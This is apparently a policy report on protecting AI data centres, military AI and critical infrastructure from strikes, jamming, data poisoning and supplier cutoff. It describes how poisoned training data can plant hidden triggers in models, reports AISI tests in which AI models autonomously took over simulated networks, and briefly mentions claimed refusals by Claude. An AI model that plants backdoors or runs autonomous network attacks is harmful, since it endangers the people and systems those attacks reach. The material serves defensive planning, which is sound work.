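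The model's feedback loops describe what happens as demand grows. A shortage of electricity, say, prompts investment in more, but new power stations take time and growth may stall meanwhile. A rival can try to cause such shortages. In simplified form, a site's usable compute is

*usable compute = the smallest of what its chips, its power and its cooling can support*

Suppose a site has chips for 100 units of work, power for 110 and cooling for 105. An attacker who destroys half the power supply cuts its output from 100 to 55 without damaging a chip. Extra chips would then be useless. Clancy and Naugle also list methods that don't require explosives, including cyberattacks, economic coercion, and propaganda that stirs up local opposition to a data centre or to the power and water projects it needs.

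They estimate the needs of 11 large sites, ten in the United States and one in China, from data collected by the research group Epoch AI. The table below shows six of the sites. The first column uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a common measure.

| Site | Capacity in H100 chips | Power (megawatts) | Cooling water (litres an hour) | Capital cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 476,000 | 614 | 375,000 | 19.6 |
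| Anthropic-Amazon Rainier, Indiana | 472,000 | 751 | 458,000 | 24.0 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Georgia | 437,000 | 506 | 309,000 | 13.8 |
| xAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | 281,000 | 279 | 170,000 | 8.9 |
| OpenAI-Oracle Stargate, Texas | 255,000 | 295 | 180,000 | 8.0 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | 168,000 | 474 | 289,000 | 15.1 |

The water figures are the power figures multiplied by 0.61 litres per kilowatt-hour. The paper gives no unit of time for them, but the arithmetic implies litres per hour. At that rate Rainier would use about 11 million litres a day. An attacker who disabled the first three sites in the table would remove 46 per cent of the capacity of all 11. But the list covers only part of either country's compute, and it goes out of date quickly. By September 2026 Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, more than three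 times the figure in the table.

The model is qualitative, so it cannot predict how many months a given strike would delay a country's AI development. Clancy and Naugle leave out poisoned training data, tampering with the chip supply, the strength of a country's AI security and improvements in efficiency. Efficiency improvements could change the results a great deal, because a developer that learns to train the same AI model with half the chips can lose half its sites and still train it. The model also leaves out other uses for the water and electricity, which matter to a government deciding whether a data centre or a steelworks should get power first.

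### Training a model and running one

Dispersing data centres slows training a model more than running a finished one. To train a large model, thousands of chips work on the same task for weeks or months. Commonly, each group of chips processes some of the data, and then all the groups exchange results before the next step. Long distances between sites can slow this exchange. For example, if a step on a single campus takes ten seconds of calculation and one second of exchange, and dispersal raises the exchange to five seconds, each step takes 15 seconds instead of 11, and a 90-day training run takes about 123 days. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by calculating and exchanging at the same time. Clancy and Naugle cite estimates that linked sites could eventually support larger training runs than any single campus, because together they could draw more power.

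Running a model is easier to spread across sites than training one because users' requests are mostly independent of one another. A request from a hospital in Leeds can go to a data centre in Manchester or Dublin if both have a copy of the model and enough spare capacity. Clancy and Naugle assume that computers running models operate at 40 per cent of capacity on average, and those training them at 80 per cent. If one of three equal sites failed, the other two would have to operate at 60 per cent to keep the models running, which is possible outside the busiest hours. They could not maintain the same amount of training, because that would require 120 per cent of their capacity.

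A developer can protect a training run without dispersing it by regularly saving a copy of the half-trained model in another region. If it saves a copy every six hours, a strike destroys at most six hours of progress. The developer would still have to find another site with enough chips, which could take months. Most vital functions can tolerate that delay, since a hospital, for example, can keep using last year's model. Governments that cannot afford to disperse everything should usually start with the computers that run models rather than those that train them.

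Data centres may become easier to disperse as training takes up a smaller share of AI capacity. That share was recently nearly 70 per cent, according to estimates that Clancy and Naugle cite, and it should fall over the next five to ten years. But AI agents need much more compute than simple chatbots, so the sites that run them are also becoming dense, power-intensive and expensive to duplicate.

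### Comparing the protections

The table compares the main options. Security analysts told EnterpriseAM that jamming and nets are among the cheaper ones, and interceptors and building underground among the more expensive. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Choice | Cost | Delay | Helps against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siting at home | High | Years | Distant wars, a foreign host's decisions | Cyberattack, sabotage, grid failure |
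| Siting with an ally | High | Years | A disaster or power shortage at home | Wars near the ally |
| Jamming and nets | Low | Weeks or months | Small drones | Missiles |
| Interceptors | High | Months or years | Drones and some missiles | Large salvos, falling debris |
| Hardened or underground buildings | High | Years | Blast and fragments | Power and cooling outside |
| Spare transformers and chips | Medium to high | Long to buy, short to install | Long repairs | Loss of the whole building |
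| Backups in another region | Low | Days or weeks | Permanent loss of data | No computers to run them on |
| Several working sites | High | Years | Loss of one site | A cause that all the sites share |

A country may lack the electricity to keep its data centres at home, where they seem safest. In April 2026 President Trump formally found that America's constrained grid was an increasing threat to national defence. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) examines the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Planned data centres there would need 48.5 gigawatts, about 30 per cent of the region's peak demand in summer 2025. The region also has half of America's aluminium capacity and 55 per cent of its titanium capacity, so in a war data centres and arms manufacturers could compete for the same power. Politics also delays construction.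 New York's governor imposed a one-year moratorium on the largest new data centres, partly to keep households from paying for power lines that the sites might never need.

The Gulf offers cheap energy and plenty of land, and its governments want the data centres. Winter-Levy has argued since before the war that building there makes the United States too dependent on other countries. Distance from the enemy also matters when choosing a site within a country. A data centre beside an airbase may benefit from the base's air defences, but it may also be hit by missiles meant for the runway. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that in March 2026 investors and analysts expected businesses to spread their data over more countries and Emirati companies to look abroad for sites. Core42 has since been expanding at two American sites, though it may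 have other reasons.

Active defences are worth having, but a successful interception can still do damage. Amazon attributed the Bahrain damage to a nearby drone strike, while Clancy and Naugle attribute it to debris from a drone that had been shot down. If they are right, defenders hit the drone and still lost the use of the data centre. Dispersal makes air defence more expensive, because one battery of interceptors might cover a whole campus, whereas five sites far apart may need five batteries.

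Burying a data centre protects the chips from most drones, but the site still needs power lines and somewhere to release its heat. Operators in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves. Building underground is easier to plan from the start than to add later, and the expense reduces the site's profit. Hardening might also unsettle a rival that relies on being able to threaten the site, a concern in the debate over MAIM.

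Spare parts can shorten the outage after an attack. Suppose a data centre earns £2 million a day and has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing its main transformer. If a new one takes a year to arrive, the expected loss is £14.6 million a year. A spare that technicians can install in ten days cuts this to £0.4 million. The owner should keep the spare well away from the original, so that one drone cannot destroy both. Spare chips are usually worse value because they are expensive and soon out of date. An operator can get some of the benefit of spare chips by deciding in advance which customers will lose service when chips run short.

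The evidence is strongest for backups in another region, since many of Amazon's customers in the Gulf recovered that way. Backups cost much less than a second data centre, but they restore a service only if there are computers to run it. When a whole region fails, many customers look for the same spare capacity at once. A ministry should therefore reserve computers as well as storage, and practise starting the service there. If the law requires the ministry to keep records inside the country, it may need an agreement to store copies with an ally.

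### How much several sites help

Suppose a service runs at three sites, any one of which can keep it going. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being lost during a crisis, independently of the others. The chance of losing all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. But suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance that a single cause disables them all, such as a faulty update to the software that manages them. If *p* is each site's own chance of loss, *n* the number of sites and *c* the chance of the shared cause, the chance of total loss is

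*P = c + (1 − c)pⁿ*

With these numbers, *P* = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, which is about 2.1 per cent. The shared cause accounts for more than 95 per cent of that. Adding a fourth site of the same kind reduces *P* only to about 2.01 per cent, while halving the chance of the shared cause reduces it to about 1.1 per cent. This could perhaps be done by installing updates at one site first and waiting a day before updating the others, which would probably cost far less than another data centre.

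Bahrain shows that a single cause can disable data centres in separate buildings. Amazon's zones had separate power and connections, which helps against a fire or flood, but they were all within reach of the same enemy. Amazon acknowledged that damage to more than one zone exceeded what its design could withstand. The Emirati plan to spread the campus around the country has the same weakness. It would force Iran to hit more targets, but every site would still be in the Gulf and probably depend on the same American chips and software.

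The 10 per cent figure is also less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy who has just hit one data centre may well attack the next deliberately, whereas lightning would hit both only by chance. Planners should raise their estimate for the remaining sites as soon as the first is lost, and move data while they can.

A fourth site is more useful when one site cannot carry the whole load. A service that needs at least two working sites fails if it loses two of its three. Adding a fourth site halves the chance of failure, from about 4.7 per cent to 2.4 per cent. A government should therefore work out how many sites it needs to meet its continuity target before deciding whether to pay for another.

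## Keeping armed forces working when AI fails or is cut off

Armed forces can lose their AI because they cannot reach the data centre that runs it, even if the data centre has survived an attack. They can also lose it because somebody has corrupted the model or its data, or because the supplier or its government has withdrawn the service. These three failures need different fallbacks, so a unit first has to recognise which one it is facing.

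An imaginary brigade uses AI to pick out enemy vehicles in drone images, plan its supply runs and translate intercepted messages. Jamming is usually obvious because the pictures freeze and the planning system stops responding, often in one valley and not in the next. Corruption can go unnoticed for weeks because the screens look normal, and the first sign may be a drone crew complaining that the software keeps missing a vehicle they can see. If the supplier withdraws the service, it may send a letter with a date, or the login may just stop working. The supplier may also withdraw only part of the service, for example by blocking anything to do with targeting but keeping the translation running. Since hackers could also cause a failed login, the brigade needs a way to reach the supplier that does not depend on the same network.

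### When jamming cuts the link

*The coming compute war in Ukraine* (Kaluderovic, 2026), an analysis for the Atlantic Council think tank, opens with a hypothetical scenario. A Ukrainian commander sends 800 autonomous drones and ground vehicles against Russian positions near Kharkiv. Eighteen minutes later, Russian jamming cuts their links to cloud computers in the West. The drones carry on with their original instructions while the Russians move their guns. Ukrainian sensors detect the move, but the software that would give the drones new targets is running abroad.

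Data can overload the links even without jamming. One high-definition video feed takes about 10 megabits a second, and a terminal for the Starlink satellite network can send 10 to 30, so each terminal carries one to three feeds. Video from all 800 machines would need at least 267 terminals. In practice only a few drones would stream video, but those feeds and constant status reports from the other drones can still fill the available links. If a drone instead processes the video on board and sends only a vehicle's type and position, a one-kilobyte report every second needs less than a thousandth of the capacity of the video.

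Kaluderovic therefore divides the computing into four layers:

| Where it runs | What it does there | Links it needs |
|---|---|---|
| On the drone or vehicle | Avoids obstacles, recognises targets, keeps formation | None |
| Servers with brigades and battalions | Match sensors to weapons, reassign targets, manage hundreds of drones | Local ones |
| Data centres in the country | Coordinate the whole theatre, combine regional sensor data, plan logistics | National networks |
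| Large data centres in allied countries | Train models, find patterns across the theatre, process long-term intelligence | Fast international links |

Some Ukrainian interceptor drones already finish their attacks without a radio link. A camera module that costs less than a smartphone locks on to a Russian drone, and the interceptor then cuts its link. This leaves nothing to jam, but the crew can no longer call the interceptor back. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* summarises the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, which require ways to deactivate a system. To meet that requirement, a drone with no radio link would need something like a timer that ends the mission.

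The servers near the front are the expensive part. Kaluderovic estimates that one able to manage a battalion's drones might cost $2 million, or $5 million with protection, spare power and cooling. She argues that spending $3 million on coordinating 500 drones does more good than spending it on extra drones that nobody coordinates. Spread over 500 drones, a $5 million server adds $10,000 to the cost of each, far more than a small attack drone costs, so the purchase makes sense only if coordination makes each drone much more effective. A server near the front is also within range of enemy artillery, so a brigade that depends on one should have a second and practise switching to it.

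Some systems are too large to run near the front line. Ukraine's DELTA system, which gives its forces a shared picture of the battlefield, needs more computing than a single cloud region offers, easily over 20,000 servers, according to RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO*. A brigade could perhaps keep a copy of the map for its own sector, but it would start going out of date as soon as the link dropped.

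Ukraine had good reason to rely on distant computers. Soon after the 2022 invasion, its ministries, universities and companies moved more than ten petabytes of data to Western cloud services, out of reach of Russian missiles. Russian strikes have since destroyed about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, which makes it hard to run more data centres at home. Russia does more of its computing within its own borders, over fibre-optic lines, and accepts lower performance. Jamming does not affect those lines, but Ukraine can attack the buildings they connect.

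Kaluderovic also calls Starlink a single point of failure. She predicts that if jamming, a cyberattack or a change in company policy cut it off, Ukraine's current way of fighting would collapse within days. A global Starlink outage in July 2025 affected Ukrainian military communications, but it lasted only a few hours, so it is weak evidence of how the army would cope with a longer one.

### When the model or its data is corrupted

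Data poisoning means adding misleading examples to a model's training data. For example, an enemy could slip images of armoured vehicles with a white stripe, labelled "tractor", into the brigade's training data. The finished model may do well in ordinary tests, which contain no striped vehicles, and then fail to flag a striped column on the day of an attack.

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that a near-constant number of poisoned samples could affect language models of different sizes, even though the larger models learned from more data. An attacker may therefore not need to control any particular share of the data. If 300 samples are enough, for instance, they make up 0.03 per cent of a million samples but only 0.0003 per cent of a hundred million. The researchers planted a simple fault in language models, so their results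 do not show how easily an enemy could mislead software that looks for tanks.

The first defence is to know where the data came from. If the brigade's software team records who supplied and labelled each image, it can remove everything from a compromised source and retrain the model. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) also recommends clearly separating the periods when a model is learning from those when troops are using it, so that poisoned data is easier to isolate. Few people should have access to the model's basic parameters. These precautions take time, which is scarce at the front. Kaluderovic describes drone tactics that work on Monday but that the Russians have countered by Friday, so a unit that spends two weeks checking new data may end up with a model that is free of poisoned data but out of date.

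Independent sensors can reveal corruption while the system is in use. If the camera software reports an empty road and a ground radar picks up a column of vehicles, one of them must be wrong. The same principle works for navigation. Kunertova describes drones that compare their camera's view with stored satellite images and motion data, so they can find their position without satellite navigation signals, which an enemy can fake.

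The brigade can also run two different models on the same images and have analysts check the images on which the models disagree, since disagreement doesn't show which model is right. This helps only if the models learned from different data, because otherwise both may have learned to ignore the white stripe. If the brigade collects 1,200 images an hour and the models disagree about 3 per cent of them, analysts have 36 extra images to check each hour.

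Once the brigade knows that a model is corrupt, it can roll back to an earlier version. It needs its own offline copy, since the supplier may have retired the old version. The brigade must also work out when the corruption began, because if the original training data was poisoned, every version is corrupt. An older version may fail to recognise vehicles that the enemy introduced last month, so the brigade has to test it on recent images before using it.

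### When the supplier is cut off

The dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows how hard it is to replace a supplier. In this case the customer's own government ended the relationship.

The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The department maintained that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply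 Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut ties with it. Days earlier, he had proposed using emergency production powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. On 4 March, he sent two formal notices, each under a different law, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

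In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic had no back door into models already deployed in national security systems. She wrote that the Defense Department could choose another vendor but could not impose such broad penalties.

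Anthropic then lost in Washington, where a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department may therefore remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not ban it from the rest of the federal government. The majority did not require proof of bad intentions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court relied partly on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. Most companies that supply AI models also train them and could in theory update them.

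Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation was still in force when Morse wrote on 20 November.

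### What replacing Claude required

Hegseth wanted contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic immediately. But the military's main AI platform, the Maven Smart System, relied on Claude. Maven helps analyse intelligence and choose targets. Its maker, the software company Palantir, had built many of Maven's instructions and workflows with Claude. According to a source cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software.

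Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude. In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a Washington Post report that Claude was still supporting the bombing campaign in Iran. According to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026), the department reportedly decided that month to adopt Maven as a long-term programme, although Maven still used Claude.

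By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). The migration was nearly complete in September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 13 October, Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026) quoted Palantir's technology chief as saying that the change had already happened with no operational impact, though Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so. If he is right, the replacement, described as "immediate", took up to seven and a half months.

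Conditions were favourable in that case because the old model kept working while engineers prepared the new ones. An ally whose supplier obeyed a foreign export ban might have a day to switch. It could prepare by keeping its instructions and test cases in a form that works with more than one model, and by getting a second supplier approved for classified networks. It should run a real task on the second model for a week every few months, since instructions written for one model may produce different results with another. The ally could also negotiate a notice period and the right to run the last version on its own computers. Running that version would keep the service going, but the ally would not receive later repairs. As a further safeguard, it could make agreements with other allies on access to models.

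NATO also uses Maven, so its members have reason to ask which models their version depends on and who could order a change. They should also test whether those models will perform the tasks they need, so that units discover any refusals in training. The appeals court cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved the problems.

### What experts expected an enemy to do

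Kunertova's paper reports a study by the Atlantic Council and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist on how enemies might attack military AI. The researchers reviewed public documents and interviewed experts. They then held a closed, unclassified workshop in Washington, where policy specialists and scholars tested the early conclusions in two scripted discussions. After the workshop, they wrote future scenarios. In the one they thought most plausible, AI gives armed forces a real advantage, and good cyber security and reliable power make the risks manageable.

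The interviewees and participants thought the most likely attacks were blinding the sensors on surveillance aircraft and satellites, spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms, cutting undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They judged people to be the most vulnerable part of military AI, because people fall for fraudulent messages, trust machines too readily and lose skills they no longer use. They ranked data and algorithms next, and computing power last. Ranking computing power last looks doubtful after the strikes on Amazon's data centres, which happened the month the study appeared.

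The workshop also considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a large swarm of AI-enabled drones. Participants ranked seven possible responses:

- Diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, came first, often together.
- Conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and directed-energy weapons such as lasers and microwaves came next.
- Economic sanctions were a medium-term measure.
- A nuclear weapon designed to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse was the least likely choice and the most escalatory. Participants agreed that using one over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

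Kunertova presents this both as an order of preference and as a ranking by how far each response might escalate the conflict. The two can differ, because a response that avoids escalation may also be ineffective. She does not say how many people took part, and experts in a seminar may choose differently from ministers whose soldiers have just died. The participants concluded that the target, the damage and the casualties determine escalation, whether or not an attack uses AI. AI can still make accidental escalation more likely, because it leaves less time to think and its errors are hard to explain.

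### Are the risks new in kind?

Kunertova argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks, although failures can have worse consequences. Much of the evidence supports her. Armies jammed radios long before they had AI, and spies have always tried to steal designs and feed their enemies false information. Suppliers could already withhold spare parts, as Truman threatened to do to the French in 1945.

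The comparison works less well when an attacker deceives a model without breaking into anything. JAPCC's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an essay from a NATO-affiliated air power centre, describes changes to individual pixels that make image software classify a school bus as an ostrich. A few pieces of tape have made self-driving vehicles swerve into the wrong lane. A human would hardly notice such changes. Engineers can often find and correct the faulty line in ordinary software, but these errors come from what the model learned, and there may be no such line.

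A paint pattern that fools an AI model works like camouflage or a dummy tank, in that it deceives the observer without breaking into any system. But a dummy tank has to fool each gunner separately, while a pattern that fools one copy of a model may fool the same model on every drone in the army. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes many units fail together.

Kunertova is therefore mostly right about what attackers want and how they get access, but her claim is weaker about finding and repairing the damage. She acknowledges that AI's complexity can make sabotage hard to distinguish from malfunction. An army that treated the problem purely as cyber security might protect its passwords well but never test whether a strip of tape can hide a tank from its models. It needs people who try to deceive its models as well as people who try to break into its networks.

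### Choosing a military fallback

Kunertova advises NATO to keep and practise using backup systems for passing on information, without making a digital copy of every procedure. The imaginary brigade would have to decide which functions to keep without AI. It might run a smaller vehicle detector on its own server, replace the supply planner with a fixed timetable, and give its few human translators only the urgent messages.

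Manual work is slower. Suppose the AI sorts all 1,200 drone images that arrive each hour. If it fails, six analysts who can each check 50 an hour will cover only 300, a quarter of the total, and must choose which roads to watch. Delay matters more for some targets than others. If manual checking adds ten minutes, the brigade can still attack a bridge, but not a gun that moves after five minutes. Against incoming drones, even a one-minute delay may be fatal, so the fallback there should probably be a simpler automatic system.

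Soldiers must also practise manual procedures. One day of drills a month takes about 5 per cent of a soldier's working time, assuming 20 working days. That is a lot if every soldier practises every procedure, so the brigade should concentrate on the functions in its continuity target. There is little public evidence on how quickly these skills fade or how much slower units are without AI. The brigade can measure both by switching off the AI without warning during an exercise.

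An armed force should sometimes practise with others. In a June 2026 policy brief, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes a NATO exercise on simultaneous cyber and physical disruptions in which teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require. Some participants joined remotely and had trouble synchronising their responses across time zones. An observer said that ministries often worked in parallel instead of together.

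### Deciding when to stop trusting the system

Commanders need a rule for switching to the fallback, because in battle it is tempting to trust an AI system that has usually been right. Kunertova recommends exercises with ambiguous data and damaged sensors, so that troops learn to question AI without losing momentum. She also wants leaders to delegate authority in advance for situations that leave no time to consult them.

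One possible rule is to switch after a set number of errors on images whose correct answers the brigade already knows. Every hour, staff mix 20 of these images into the normal flow and count the system's errors. Suppose a healthy system gets 95 per cent right and a damaged one 70 per cent, with each error independent of the others. The table shows the results of switching after three, four or five errors.

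| Errors that trigger the switch | False alarms with a healthy system | Chance of catching a damaged system in one test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | One every 13 hours | 96% |
| 4 or more | One every 63 hours | 89% |
| 5 or more | One every 16 days | 76% |

A brigade that switches after three errors will soon tire of false alarms. If it waits for five, it will still detect the damaged system within two tests about 94 per cent of the time. The right number depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A supply planner can wait for the second test, but software that helps choose targets should probably stop sooner.

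This test will miss a poisoned model that fails only when it encounters a white stripe, unless one of the test images contains the stripe. The rule should therefore also let a drone crew stop using the software when what they see or another sensor contradicts it on something important. Any crew should be able to switch to the fallback, but only the commander should be able to switch back, after technicians have checked the software. The brigade should keep the exact threshold secret, since an enemy who knew it might stage just enough errors to make the brigade abandon a working system.

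## Keeping essential services running through AI failures and AI-enabled attacks

A water company that stops trusting its AI may no longer employ anyone who knows how to run the pumps without it, whereas a brigade can fall back on its own soldiers. Companies that supply power, water, transport, telecoms and payments increasingly use AI, and AI depends on most of these services, so a failure in either can spread to the other.

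### Dependence in both directions

Electricity companies use AI to balance the load on the grid and spot odd behaviour, and transport operators use it to coordinate traffic, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. The data centres that run the AI need electricity, cooling water and telecoms.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, report on a year of research into this two-way dependence for the Carnegie Endowment. They collected the best existing practices for introducing new technology safely and applied them to AI in critical infrastructure. They conclude that American operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to guard against its risks. They see a parallel with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, but think the stakes are higher now. An AI failure at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert, while one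 at a water company may leave customers without water.

They also expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when it fails. So they want governments and companies to apply their remedies now, before changing course becomes too expensive. Their argument for acting early is plausible but hard to test. An operator that waits will learn which failures actually happen, but by then it may have lost the people who could run the plant by hand.

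### One bad forecast on a power grid

Suppose a region needs 10,000 megawatts on a winter evening. An AI model forecasts demand, and scheduling software uses the forecast to set each power station's output. A broken weather feed keeps sending temperatures from a mild afternoon, so the model forecasts only 8,500 megawatts.

The software accepts the forecast and schedules 1,500 megawatts too little generation. Reserve stations automatically supply 1,000 megawatts. To save the rest of the grid, automatic switches cut off districts that use the remaining 500 megawatts.

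The failure then spreads to other firms. The neighbouring grid company buys its forecasts from the same supplier and has made the same mistake, so it has no power to spare. In the districts without power, water pumps stop and phone masts switch to batteries that last a few hours. The data centre that runs the forecasting model starts its generators, and if those fail, the grid company loses the model as well.

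Control room staff turn off the automatic scheduling. They estimate demand from the same evening last week, adjust it for the cold, and telephone the power stations. They can't reconnect everyone at once, because heaters and fridges that have been off for two hours will all start together, and districts that normally use 500 megawatts might briefly draw 750. They reconnect one-fifth of the districts at a time and wait for each group's demand to settle. The model stays off until someone finds the broken feed, and then runs alongside the manual forecast for a day before it controls anything again.

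A required delay between production cuts could have stopped this early. Suppose the software may cut production by only 300 megawatts every 15 minutes without human approval. The reserves can cover the first three cuts, so nobody loses power until the fourth, 45 minutes after the first. Meanwhile, staff can see the reserves draining although no power station has failed, which suggests that the forecast is wrong. The drawback is that staff must approve every large cut on evenings when demand really does fall quickly.

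A second forecast based on a separate weather feed would have exposed the error, and the switches that cut off districts should work without AI or a network connection. But the delay and the second forecast help little unless someone in the control room has the skill and authority to overrule the software.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that people should take over once a failure starts to spread, because AI systems designed for uncertainty that statistics can describe cope badly with cascading failures that go beyond their training. They propose four levels of human oversight, depending on how complex and risky the task is and how severe the consequences could be. On a power grid, for example, an AI model might act alone on ordinary days but only give advice once any district has lost power.

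### What past outages show

An outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 followed a similar course. By Amazon's account, two automated processes interfered with each other and erased the internet address of a database service in Virginia. The automation could not repair the damage, and engineers took nearly three hours to restore the address by hand. By then other services had built up large backlogs, so full recovery took about 15 hours. Engineers had to limit new requests and, at one point, switch off an automatic safety system that was taking working equipment out of service.

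On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers one at a time, and restoring nearly all of them took about ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, which models such losses for insurers, estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion.

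Pendleton and his co-authors warned in January 2024 about relying on a handful of cloud companies, and they see later outages as confirmation. But equipment from several manufacturers can also fail together. On the night of 11 October 2026, an attacker tampered with refrigeration controls in about 700 French shops, causing losses in the millions of euros. Playtech's *Atacurile cibernetice asupra supermarketurilor din Europa au provocat pierderi*, which draws on the trade publication Dark Reading, reports that some of the controllers could be accessed over the internet with the username "admin" and the current date as the password. A researcher at the security firm SentinelLABS attributed the spread more to this shared exposure than to any one manufacturer's dominance.

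Similar attacks hit other European countries three weeks later. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that attackers set a Stockholm shop's freezers to 50°C at about 2 a.m., hours before the staff noticed. In Belgium, technicians worked through the night to disconnect affected units from the network. A cheap thermometer with its own alarm might have saved much of the food. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI, and they probably didn't need it because the passwords were so weak.

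Much of this experience applies to AI services. They too have few suppliers, and fixing the original fault may be the quickest part of recovery.

AI failures are harder to deal with than past outages for two reasons. First, a model whose forecasts are 15 per cent too low can go unnoticed, as the brigade's corrupted model did, so figures on past outages are little help in estimating losses of that kind. Second, a company that has replaced its staff with AI may take longer to recover because it has fewer people to do the work manually, whereas some airlines could still write boarding passes by hand in the 2024 outage.

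### What the simulated attacks measure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, without human help. The first range, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

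A newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it also completed Cooling Tower, a range focused on the technology that controls physical equipment. In December AISI published results for a harder range called Zero Energy. The table combines these results with the run counts in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

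| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

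The rise from three to six successes may be partly luck. A model that succeeds 45 per cent of the time will succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about 27 per cent of the time, and in six or more about 26 per cent of the time. The change on Zero Energy is too large for luck to explain. AISI had spent five months building that range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

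The first two ranges were easy targets. AISI gave the models access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. Zero Energy has much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in, but it still differs from a defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main differences:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
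- The range had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to respond.
- Some of the Windows security features were off, and the software lacked recent updates.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login details.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

Some of these differences may matter less than they seem, because many companies have weaker security than Zero Energy and a human attacker could help the model. But the security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

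Detecting intruders quickly may matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a security team that found and isolated an intruder within five hours would have stopped every run. If nobody at a company reads the alarms from six on Friday evening to eight on Monday morning, an attacker has 62 hours, and the median run took only 15.4. The median run cost $168, so an attacker who already had access to 100 such networks could try them all for about $17,000.

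### Attacks outside the laboratory

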